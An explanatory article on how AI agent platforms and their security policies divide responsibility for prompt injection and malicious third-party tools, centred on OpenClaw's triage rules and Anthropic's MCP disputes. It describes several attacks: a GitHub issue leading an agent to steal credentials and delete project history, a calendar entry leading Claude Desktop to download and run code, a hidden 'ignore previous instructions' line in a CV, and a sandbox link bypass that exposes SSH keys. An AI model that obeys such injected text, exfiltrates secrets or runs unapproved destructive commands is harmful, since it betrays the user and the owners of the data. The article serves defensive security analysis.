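# How AI agent platforms assign security responsibility to their users

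## Agent platforms, third-party tools and trust boundaries

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model act through tools on a user's computer or accounts. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent platform turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or answering an email. It then feeds the results back to the model so that it can choose the next action.

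Much of what an agent can do comes from third-party tools, which are add-ons written by someone other than the platform's maker. Many platforms, including OpenClaw, have security policies that do not count anything a tool does after the user installs it as a flaw in the platform. These policies rest on a threat model, which describes the attackers and attacks that the maker intends the product to withstand. They also set trust boundaries, which are the points in a system where one party must check data or requests from another before relying on them.

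Six parties affect what an agent does. The model developer trains the language model. The platform maker writes the software that connects the model to tools and chooses the default permissions. A tool author writes an add-on, and a marketplace distributes it. An employer may pick the platform and own the data on the machine. The user installs tools, makes requests and approves actions. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, Anthropic develops the Claude models and makes Claude Code.

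### Kinds of third-party tool

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and functions. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application in front of the user, here the agent platform. It handles permissions and consent and passes text to and from the model. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. The server can run on the user's own machine or as a remote service. The full conversation stays with the host, so a server should receive only the information it needs.

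A skill is a package of written instructions for a kind of task. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, a skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md and often scripts and reference documents.

The term "plugin" is used more loosely. In Claude Code it means an installable package that may contain skills and MCP servers. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 were much narrower. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) says that each one gave the model a fixed list of operations on the provider's own server, ran no code on the user's machine, and had to pass a review before publication. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. MCP kept the defined operations but dropped the mandatory review and allowed servers to run locally. Skills replaced the defined operations with free-form prose,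 which made them easy to write. Each step gave tool authors more freedom but removed a check that someone else had been making on users' behalf.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has installed a calendar MCP server and a skill for handling meetings on a platform that can also run commands. The user types "check my calendar and deal with it". The steps below follow the message order in the MCP documentation and the execution path that *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents in general.

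1. Before the user types anything, installation has put the calendar server's code on the machine. The platform has also loaded the name and description of each skill. (Enters here: the tool authors' code and text.)
2. The platform joins the request to its own standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and any stored memory, and passes all of it to the model. (Enters here: the tool authors' descriptions, and whatever earlier sessions left in memory.)
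3. The model proposes an action, a call to the calendar tool. The platform may check the call against its rules or show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it.
4. The client sends the call to the server, and the tool author's code runs. The server can reply with a request for more input, which the client may forward to the model. (Enters here: more of the tool author's text.)
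5. The server returns the calendar entries. Anyone able to send the user an invitation can have written their titles and descriptions. (Enters here: text from strangers.)
6. The model works out from the entries what "deal with it" should mean. If the meeting skill looks relevant, the agent reads its full instructions and may run its scripts. (Enters here: the skill author's text and code.)
7. The model proposes further actions, such as sending a reply or running a command. Tools carry them out and return their output, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. (Enters here: whatever text the output contains.)

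The only action the user's seven-word request specifies is looking at the calendar. Everything after that depends on text that other people wrote, which is why such a request could open an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)*, a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats it as a normal feature of the product that users give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to fill them in with instructions it finds along the way. A platform that refused every outside instruction would be of little use for requests like this one.

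### Instructions and data in one stream

In a prompt injection, text in the content a model reads makes it follow someone other than its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction.

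Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevented this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's input, so the database cannot interpret the input as a command. This remedy depends on SQL having a grammar that separates commands from content. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A model receives everything in step 2 and after as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can put tags around untrusted text or train a model to give it less weight. These measures make attacks harder but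 don't give the model a separate channel for commands.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that preventing every attack is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless something enforces a separation between them. The proof does not show how rare successful attacks can become, and measurements of this are more encouraging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

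Later models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On 129 browser scenarios, two safeguards outside the model cut the rate from 3.7% to zero. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. These improvements are large, and for many users they may matter more than the impossibility proof. But an attacker can send the same invitation to thousands of people, so a success rate of one or two percent still produces victims.

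### What a tool can reach

The damage a successful injection or a malicious tool can do depends on its privileges. A program that a user starts on an ordinary desktop computer normally inherits the user's permissions, so it can open the same files and use the network in the same way. Local MCP servers work this way, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises platforms to warn users that a server runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it.

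A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, which has since added modes that isolate files and network access. A remote server's code never runs on the user's machine, but it can still use any account access the user has granted it.

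Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which no tool is malicious. A developer asks OpenClaw to summarise recent GitHub issues, which are public comments on a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the file holding the developer's cloud credentials, send its contents to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's own access to files, commands and the network, so each step is an ordinary local action, and the log lists tool calls that look legitimate.

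Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker induces a component with higher privileges to use them on the attacker's behalf. The MCP documentation applies the term to a narrower login flaw, in which an attacker exploits consent that the user gave earlier to a different client. The conventional fix for that flaw is for the server to record consent for each client separately. David C expects no such fix for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", and says designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. One rule he recommends, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly to the calendar request, this rule would protect the user, but the agent could do almost nothing after reading a stranger's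 invitation and so could not complete the errand.

### Three senses of responsibility

If an invitation leads the agent to delete a folder of work, "Who is responsible?" can mean who could have prevented the deletion, who was expected to prevent it, or who bears the loss, and these may be different parties.

The platform maker could have prevented the incident by confining the agent to a sandbox, the model developer by training a more resistant model, and the user by refusing a permission prompt, if one appeared and the user understood it. Specifications, policies and custom determine what each party is expected to do. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users "should understand what each tool does" before they authorise it. According to the specification, the protocol itself cannot enforce these requirements. The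 owner of the folder, who may be the user's employer, initially bears the loss unless a contract or a court shifts it to someone else.

A platform's security policy covers only part of what users can expect from its maintainers. When maintainers label a report out of scope, they mean that they will not treat it as a vulnerability. The label does not show that the maker was unable to prevent the harm or that the user could have prevented it, and it does not by itself determine who bears the loss.

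### The precedent in Windows

Software vendors drew such lines long before agents existed. In 2000 Scott Culp published Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a list of problems that Microsoft's security staff considered real but not product flaws. The first law is that if a bad guy persuades you to run his program on your computer, "it's not your computer anymore". A running program can do anything its user can do, and Culp told readers not to wait for a patch, because no vendor could supply one. He advised them to ask who made a program before running it, as they would with a sandwich from a stranger before eating it.

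*Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* (Johansson, 2008) defended the law, saying its point is that the operator of a computer must take responsibility for the software that runs on it. The article also recorded the objection that the laws gave Microsoft an excuse not to fix things. The third law, on physical access to a computer, did serve in several cases as grounds for dismissing vulnerability reports. Disk encryption has since weakened that law somewhat by protecting much of what a laptop thief could once have read, and Microsoft undertakes to fix failures in BitLocker, its own version. What a vendor considers unfixable can therefore depend on the technology available at the time.

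Microsoft published its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* in 2018 and has revised them several times since. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for a reported vulnerability if it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. If the vulnerability fails either test, Microsoft by default considers it for a later version of Windows. The criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust.

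| Part of Windows | Purpose | Does Microsoft intend to service it? |
|---|---|---|
| User boundary | Keeps one user out of another's code and data | Yes |
| AppContainer sandbox | Keeps a sandboxed process from reaching outside its sandbox | Yes |
| Web browser boundary | Keeps a website away from other sites' data and from the browser's own code | Yes |
| Administrator to kernel | None: administrators already control the machine's security | No |
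| User Account Control | Asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes | No |

Microsoft treats something as a security boundary only if it has named it as one. User Account Control, the dialogue box that asks whether to let a program make changes to the computer, is the closest Windows equivalent to an agent's permission prompt. Microsoft lists it among features that add protection without providing a robust defence, so by default it does not issue a security update when someone finds a way around the prompt. Johansson similarly explains that "security boundary" means the vendor is responsible for fixing breaches, not that breaches are impossible.

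### Content that causes actions

Culp's first law concerns a user's decision to run a program, but the calendar attack requires no such decision. Even if the server's author is honest and the server works exactly as intended, a harmful instruction can arrive months after installation in an invitation from a stranger. Checking who wrote the calendar server doesn't help the user judge who will send the next invitation.

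Web pages have carried scripts for decades, and browsers limit the risk because they know the address each script came from and can confine what it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents mostly lack both protections, because the source of an instruction is hard to establish and confinement is either missing or depends on the model's own training to rank some instructions above others. Phone app permissions are also a poor model for agents. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, whereas an agent's job changes with every request. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and having separate software check each action against a policy before it happens. Somebody still has to write that policy, and the paper leaves open how to verify that it captures what the user wanted.

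Windows offers a precedent for either answer to the calendar case. Microsoft largely leaves users to judge the programs they choose to run, but it commits to fixing the browser when a web page breaks out of it. An installed calendar server looks like one of those programs, while the invitation it fetches looks much more like a web page, except that it reaches the model through a tool the user has already approved.

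## How security policies decide which reports count

If the calendar tool in that example is an OpenClaw plugin, the project's security policy covers both the tool and the invitation. OpenClaw's maintainers expect an installed plugin to be able to read files and run commands. They don't count a hidden instruction in an invitation as a vulnerability unless it gets the agent past a control that OpenClaw promises to enforce, such as a login check or a sandbox. Such an attack is a boundary bypass, and most decisions under the policy depend on whether a report describes one.

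The policy's rules are in the file SECURITY.md in OpenClaw's code repository, and the project's documentation repeats and expands on them. In both, the gateway is the OpenClaw process that receives messages from chat apps, applies the settings and passes work to the agent. The operator is the person who runs the gateway. On a home computer, the operator is usually the user.

### From report to decision

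In February 2026 OpenClaw asked reporters for the steps to reproduce a problem, an assessment of its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. The SECURITY.md file in its repository later required eight fields. According to OpenClaw's public trust page for its security programme, maintainers give lower priority to reports that lack reproduction steps, demonstrated impact or advice on a fix. They ask for a proposed fix partly to filter out reports from automated scanners, which flag many theoretical problems.

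A March 2026 report in GitLab's advisory database shows how much work a good submission takes. The reporter had found a chat command that changed the list of approved contacts without checking for administrator rights. They cited the exact lines of source code, named the release tested and its publication time to the second, explained how the problem differed from three earlier advisories, and argued that it was in scope under SECURITY.md. A user whose keys have gone missing could describe the loss but could rarely write a report like this.

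OpenClaw's *Incident response* and OpenClaw's *Security Triage* set out what happens next. The triage guide is itself a skill, with instructions for an AI agent that helps maintainers reach a decision and drafts the reply. Put together, the two documents give roughly this procedure:

1. Identify the affected component and version, and the trust boundary at stake.
2. Check the claim against the latest release. If that release has the problem, the report stays open even when developers have already corrected the unreleased code.
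3. Look for an earlier advisory or fix that covers the same problem.
4. Compare the report with the scope and exclusions in SECURITY.md.
5. Classify it as a security issue, as hardening or as needing no action. Hardening means an improvement that maintainers may make without conceding that the old behaviour was a vulnerability.

Maintainers may close a report only if it duplicates another, misdescribes how the released software behaves, falls out of scope, or concerns a problem they fixed before any release contained it. For the remaining reports, the trust page sets targets of responding to critical flaws within 24 hours and fixing them within 7 days, and of fixing high-severity flaws within 30 days.

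### Injections, plugins and operators

OpenClaw's security policy excludes "prompt-injection-only attacks (without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass)". If a researcher shows that text on a web page can make the agent delete a folder, that alone does not count as a vulnerability. The researcher must also show that the agent got around a restriction that should have stopped the deletion.

OpenClaw's rule on plugins follows from how it runs them. It loads plugins inside the gateway's own process and treats them as "trusted code", with the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw says it is "expected inside this trust boundary" for plugins to read files, run commands and read environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys. A valid report has to show something more, such as a plugin that loads without authentication or escapes a path restriction. OpenClaw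 also says that maintainers typically close a report without a code change if it only shows what a malicious plugin does after the operator has installed it.

The rule on operators limits who can count as a victim. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one gateway for "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, so people who don't trust one another need separate gateways. If a flatmate uses a shared agent to read someone else's files, they haven't crossed a boundary that OpenClaw promises to enforce.

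### How the exclusions multiplied

In February 2026, OpenClaw's SECURITY.md had three exclusions: exposing OpenClaw to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and prompt injection attacks. The maintainers then added the section on plugins. Next, they excluded deployments in which operators who don't trust each other share a gateway, and reports that require write access to OpenClaw's own settings or memory files. Later versions added narrower exclusions. One covers reports in which an operator's own configuration values slow or stop the software, although maintainers may still harden the code against them. Another covers reports whose only complaint is that the operator turned on a setting with "dangerous" in its name.

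One change instead allowed more reports to count. The February text excluded all prompt injection attacks, while the later wording excludes them only when they stand alone. A researcher who combines an injection with a sandbox escape therefore has clear grounds for having the report considered.

The documentation has a longer list of findings that maintainers usually close without action. The list grew from eight entries in May 2026 to ten by September. Most entries apply the same premise, a single trusted operator, to particular features. OpenClaw introduced the May list as patterns that people often report, so these entries mainly save maintainers from repeating the same reply.

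OpenClaw's *Release notes* warned people with shared gateways that agents with session tools could now, by default, read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. By September, the no-action list included reports that treat this default access as a vulnerability. The maintainers had explained how to reverse the change, but an operator who skipped the release notes would have lost some privacy without making any decision.

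### The advisory that recorded a clarification

A researcher reported a function that lets OpenClaw plugins run commands on the computer. The maintainers answered that plugins already have the same privileges as OpenClaw, so the function gives them no additional power. They described the report's entry in GitHub's database of security advisories, GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf, as a "trust-boundary clarification". OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, republishes the entry as *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026).

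The entry still looks like a vulnerability record, with a severity score of 6.9 out of 10, the standard category for operating-system command injection, and a list showing versions up to 2026.2.17 as affected and 2026.2.19 as fixed. Its remedies are advice to install only trusted plugins and keep an explicit list of permitted ones, and a note that SECURITY.md now describes such functions as conveniences that provide no sandbox. Neither the advice nor the note prevents a permitted plugin from running commands.

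Software that scans for known vulnerabilities by version number will therefore flag 2026.2.17 and pass 2026.2.19, even though both versions trust plugins to the same degree. The advisory's score is also odd, because it is calculated as if an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user, when the risk arises only after someone installs the plugin. But the advisory is more useful to people who read its text than a private refusal would have been, because it publicly documents how much power plugins have.

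### One report, with and without a sandbox bypass

Suppose a user installs a plugin advertised as a calendar organizer. The plugin also sends a stranger the private keys in the user's .ssh folder, which give access to remote servers. A researcher reproduces the theft on the latest release and submits a report with every required field complete.

Suppose the user has also turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs the agent's commands in a separate container. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes a check that blocks connections between this container and certain folders, including .ssh, and follows disguised links to their targets. The researcher finds a link that gets past the check. The plugin uses it, and a command inside the sandbox reads the keys.

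| Question | Plugin reads the keys directly | Plugin reads the keys through a flaw in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theft work on the latest release? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the user choose to install the plugin? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a promised control fail? | No, plugins may read files | Yes, a sandboxed command reached a blocked folder |
| Likely decision | Closed without action | Accepted as a vulnerability |

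The user loses the same keys either way, so the distinction will probably seem arbitrary to them. Fixing the link would not protect them from this plugin, which runs in the gateway, outside the sandbox, and could go back to reading the folder directly. It would protect people who have no malicious plugin but whose agent might follow the same kind of link after reading a hostile web page. For the maintainers, fixing the sandbox flaw is a sensible use of time because it helps many users, while preventing the plain theft would require redesigning how plugins run.

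### Vulnerability or documented risk

A vulnerability is a failure of something the maker promised, while a documented risk is harm that can happen even when everything works as the maker described. Makers normally respond to a vulnerability with a patch, a numbered advisory and credit for the finder, and automated tools can then warn people who run the old version. If the problem is a documented risk, users get only a paragraph, which they have to find, understand and act on themselves.

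The maintainers have accepted serious reports about plugins and injections, even though they write the promises and could in principle define every awkward problem as a documented risk. GitLab's *Workspace plugin auto-discovery allowed code execution from cloned repositories* (2026) describes a malicious plugin hidden in a software project. OpenClaw loaded the plugin as soon as someone ran the program from that project's folder, even if they had never agreed to trust or install it. A plugin that a user installs on purpose could contain exactly the same code, but the maintainers treated this case as a vulnerability because the user had not decided to trust the plugin.

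Another accepted case began with prompt injection alone. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a guard meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. Developers maintained its list of protected settings by hand, and the list fell behind as they added new ones. A model under an attacker's influence could permanently change how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials, which crossed the boundary the maintainers had promised between the model and the operator.

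The design has since changed. By September 2026, the tool in question could no longer write settings, and the agent now passes such requests to a separate tool. On an installation with full access, which can be the default, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without asking anyone. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* still requires a person to approve any change that would broaden this authority, so the model cannot raise its own permissions. Within that limit, some lasting changes that a model compromised by prompt injection might request are now part of normal operation.

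Later advisories repeat the general rule even when they acknowledge a specific flaw. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* (July 2026) reported that a Slack user authorized to approve only commands could also approve plugin actions. The advisory adds that installed plugins remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary.

### What OpenClaw does by default

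An attacker can bypass a control only if the control is on, so default settings affect which reports count. OpenClaw's pages have described its defaults differently. In May 2026, the trust page described commands outside an approved list as "denied by default", with a prompt to the user. Security documentation from the same month described commands running on the host (the user's computer) without approval prompts, and called this "intentional UX", a deliberate user-experience choice. In October, OpenClaw's *Security* opened by describing the defaults as "conservative". Two more detailed pages, OpenClaw's *Exec tool* from October and *Exec approvals* from late November, give the actual values.

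| Page | Date | Account of the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Trust page | May 2026 | Commands outside the approved list need the user's approval |
| Security documentation | May 2026 | Host commands run without approval |
| *Security* | October 2026 | Conservative settings for network access and incoming messages |
| *Exec tool* | October 2026 | Host commands run without approval, and the sandbox is off |
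| *Exec approvals* | November 2026 | Host commands need no approved list, and prompts are off |

According to the November page, an ordinary installation of OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking, and the user has to turn on the sandbox. The trust page probably describes an earlier default, because an April copy of OpenClaw's documentation calls unprompted execution "now the default host behavior". The trust page also told users to check that command security was not set to "full" unless they intended it, although "full" was the default at the time.

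"Conservative" accurately describes the settings the October page lists. The gateway normally accepts connections only from the same machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and group chats need prior permission. These settings keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they do little about the calendar invitation, which reaches the agent because the user asked it to look. The page tells readers they are "in good shape" on these defaults, and a non-expert could easily take that to cover commands as well.

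The trust page's claim that "nothing is out of scope" appears above a list of components that the security programme intends to review, including the apps, the ClawHub marketplace and third-party plugins. SECURITY.md excludes certain types of report, so the programme can cover a plugin while a report of that plugin's malicious behaviour is out of scope. A researcher who had read only the trust page could reasonably expect the maintainers to accept that report. The trust page also offered to consider rewards for serious findings case by case, while early versions of SECURITY.md offered no bounty programme or budget for paid reports.

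These defaults narrow what can count as a vulnerability. On a standard installation, no approval prompt or sandbox stops a hidden instruction from making the agent run a harmful command, so the attack bypasses nothing. If the user has turned approvals on and the command runs without one, the same attack may count as a bypass of approvals, which the May documentation lists among the boundaries that count. Maintainers therefore commit to fixing more kinds of failure for users who turn on protections than for those who never open the settings. The latter are also less likely to understand what they have accepted.

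OpenClaw's maintainers have built an intermediate mode in which a second model reviews unfamiliar commands and refers doubtful ones to a person. *Permission modes* recommends it for coding agents. *Safer Than YOLO*, the post that introduced the mode, left it optional and said of the existing default, "We are not changing the default today." The post gives operator choice as the reason and says the maintainers may make the reviewed mode a default for more users if it proves useful. It was still optional in late November.

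### The maintainers' case

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, argued for the policy in a post on the project's blog. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security advisories, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Steinberger describes many of the rejected reports as discoveries that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, or that someone who already has a password can use it.

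Some of the many reports were machine-generated. Steinberger points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its bounty programme in January after receiving many reports that sounded technical but contained nothing exploitable. OpenClaw is also a popular target because publishing a vulnerability in it helps a researcher's career. Each report takes time to reproduce and assess, and most of the maintainers have other jobs. Steinberger wanted "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and maintainers could cite SECURITY.md when closing a report.

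The technical argument starts from the model's weakness. The trust model page tells operators to "assume the model can be manipulated", so they should decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and consider the model last. If everyone already accepts that an attacker can fool the model, one more example gives the maintainers nothing specific to fix. Their time is better spent on controls that hold when the model fails. David C gives designers similar advice.

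This is a strong argument for closing most injection-only reports but a weaker defence of the defaults. The same page tells operators to design "so manipulation has limited blast radius", meaning a fooled model should do little damage. With the sandbox and prompts off, a fooled model can do nearly anything the user can. The maintainers would reply that a personal assistant has one trusted user and is only useful with broad access. That addresses the danger from strangers who message the agent, but not the danger from emails and web pages that the trusted user asks it to read.

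The maintainers judged reports by their own rules, so the 746 they marked invalid could include a well-documented theft by an installed plugin. The 535 published advisories include the March clarification, so not all of them describe vulnerabilities. Even so, the maintainers published about two-fifths of what they received. They fixed login flaws, sandbox escapes and mistakes in the approval system, and sometimes removed features that single-user installations could have used safely, so they were probably not just trying to turn researchers away.

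The project has also gained resources since SECURITY.md described it as a labour of love. By the time of Steinberger's post, two people working for the OpenClaw Foundation handled releases, Tencent had supplied full-time maintainers, and Nvidia had contributed engineering time. OpenAI, where Steinberger leads a team, provided computing and a tool for finding flaws. A shortage of volunteers explains the early policy better than it explains why the default is still in place in late 2026.

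Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had switched off safeguards and given the agents broad command access with no sandbox, and Steinberger thinks they presented the results as typical of the default setup. His complaint is fair about the disabled safeguards and about letting outsiders share an agent built for one person. But by the time of the post, OpenClaw did run commands without asking the user and without a sandbox by default.

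### Bounties at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

The large developers pay for some injection reports that OpenClaw would close. They revise their terms often, and the terms below date from October 2025 to March 2026.

Google opened a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. Its highest base reward, $20,000, was for attacks that make a leading product take a harmful action on a victim's account or data. One example was an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Google also offered rewards for injections that send a victim's private data to an attacker. It excluded jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules, and other complaints about a model's answers. The terms were narrower for Antigravity, a coding agent that Google launched the next month. Google listed known issues, including untrusted content leading the agent to leak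 data or run harmful commands, and declined to reward reports of these issues while it worked on fixes.

Microsoft grades prompt injections by their effect on people other than the attacker. An injection that steals another user's data without the victim clicking anything can count as critical, and one that needs a click ranks lower. If only the attacker sees the altered output, Microsoft does not treat the injection as a vulnerability. In December 2025, Microsoft extended its bounties to critical flaws in third-party and open-source code that affect its online services. The extension covers a faulty component inside a Microsoft service, but it much less clearly covers an MCP server that a user installs on a home computer.

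OpenAI's original 2023 bounty programme excluded jailbreaks and similar problems with model output. In March 2026 OpenAI added a programme for safety problems that accepts third-party prompt injections if the attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. This threshold means OpenAI's staff can reproduce the attacks, but it excludes an attack that works only once in fifty attempts.

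All three companies thus judge a report by what happened to the victim, while OpenClaw's maintainers judge it by which control failed. Reporting an invitation that makes an agent send private files to a stranger could earn a reward if the agent is a covered Google or OpenAI product, but on a default OpenClaw installation the same problem would be a documented risk. This is partly because the companies can pay people to read reports, and can retrain their own models or change a hosted service for every user at once. OpenClaw's maintainers work with models that other companies train, on computers they don't control. When a large developer's agent also runs on the user's own computer, as Antigravity does, the developer's terms are more like OpenClaw's. Anthropic has given researchers similar answers about local extensions to Claude.

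## What a user accepts by installing a tool or trusting a folder

Those answers rest on something the user did earlier, such as installing an extension or telling Claude Code that a folder is safe. The user decides once, based on what they can see at the time, and the platform applies that decision to events weeks or months later. Three disputes in 2026 were about how much one such decision should cover. In each, security researchers found a way for a stranger to run a program on someone else's computer, and Anthropic replied that its software was behaving as intended.

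### A calendar entry and two approved tools

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for using Claude on a personal computer. Its extensions are local MCP servers that people install with one click, as they would a browser extension. In February 2026 the browser security firm LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The report points out that, unlike browser extensions, Claude Desktop extensions run without a sandbox.

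In LayerX's demonstration, the user had connected Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands on the computer. The user asked Claude to check their latest events "and then take care of it for me". One entry, titled "Task Management", contained instructions to download and run some code. LayerX had not hidden or disguised them. Claude carried them out without showing a confirmation prompt, which gave whoever wrote the entry control of the machine. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

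The user had agreed to let Claude read a calendar and, separately, to let it run commands. Neither permission alone lets a stranger run anything. The danger comes from combining them, and the user never decided whether to allow that. Someone with ten tools has 45 pairs to think about, and installing an eleventh adds ten more.

LayerX argued that calendar data should not pass to a tool that can run commands unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. It advised against using MCP connectors on security-sensitive computers until Anthropic added safeguards. Roy Paz, who led the research, called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI product.

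Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic told LayerX the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which local servers to run and grant them permissions. A spokesperson later added that the victim must have installed the tools intentionally "and granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with any third-party software.

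LayerX calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim approves nothing after the entry arrives, while Anthropic counts the approvals the victim gave before then, so the two descriptions can both be accurate. But someone who lets Desktop Commander run without permission prompts probably expects it to run commands only for their own requests, and may not realise that anyone who can send them an invitation can now issue commands too.

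The consent rules in the MCP specification don't settle what a user has accepted. A standing permission could reasonably count as the explicit consent they require, and the victim LayerX describes could have fully understood both tools and still not foreseen the attack.

LayerX's remedy has a similar weakness. If Claude Desktop asked once whether to let calendar text trigger commands, a user with a good reason to say yes would also be approving every later invitation. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports a stricter rule from Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro, under which an agent should combine at most two of four capabilities: communicating with the outside world, reaching sensitive data, processing untrusted content and keeping long-term storage. The agent in LayerX's demonstration had at least the first three. The rule would have blocked the attack,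 but also much of what people install such agents to do. According to LayerX's researchers, Anthropic declined a fix because it would have limited how freely Claude could combine tools.

### A configuration value that starts a program

To use a local MCP server, a platform reads a configuration entry that names a program and its options, starts that program, and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the basic text channels that programs use. This is MCP's local transport, or "stdio". Most developers use official development kits, which Anthropic maintains, instead of writing the code for it themselves.

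The kits start whatever program the entry names. If the program is not an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after running it. In April 2026 the software security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which called this design a critical vulnerability.

When someone adds an MCP server to their own computer, they agree to run a program, so this is simply how installation works. OX Security's more serious examples involve an entry that somebody else supplied. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, is meant for use on a local machine, but OX found more than 915 copies exposed to the internet. A visitor could take over the server running one of these copies by adding an MCP entry, without logging in. The people who ran those copies had not agreed to let visitors choose which programs LangFlow started.

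In an attack on Windsurf, an AI code editor, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from a website. The site sent Windsurf different text, with instructions that made the agent add an entry to its own MCP configuration. Windsurf then started the new "server" without asking the victim, who had not agreed to install anything.

OX reported more than 150 million downloads of affected software and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download count reflects how widely developers use the kits but doesn't measure how often a stranger can write the entry. The individual cases are better evidence. They led to at least ten vulnerabilities being listed as high or critical in the public CVE register, and the makers of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT issued patches.

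OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January and proposed four changes. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* lists all four; its author also promotes his own security gateway for agents. The right-hand columns below give an assessment of what each change could achieve.

| OX's proposed fix | What it could prevent | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Start only programs declared in a manifest, not arbitrary commands | A website visitor typing in a command of their choice | A harmful program with a valid manifest |
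| Block high-risk commands by default | Direct use of the most dangerous system programs | Permitted programs that can start other programs |
| Make developers turn on a "dangerous mode" before building commands from changing input | Developers passing on a stranger's text without noticing the risk | Developers who turn it on and check the text badly |
| Require marketplaces to demand manifests signed by a verified developer | Anonymous uploads | A dishonest developer, or a stolen account |

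OX's tests show the limits of blocking commands. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already accepted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past this in one step by using a permitted program's option to run other programs. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* made the related objection that an attacker who controls both the entry and the server can leave the entry looking innocent and put the harmful code in the server. The objection is strong where people install tools from a marketplace, but weak in the LangFlow case, where a manifest could have limited visitors to servers the operator had already chosen.

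The "dangerous mode" looks like the most useful of the four for the effort involved. It wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would warn developers of the risk while they were still writing the code, and it needs only a change to the kits. Anthropic gave MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, but as the maintainer of the kits it could have made this change.

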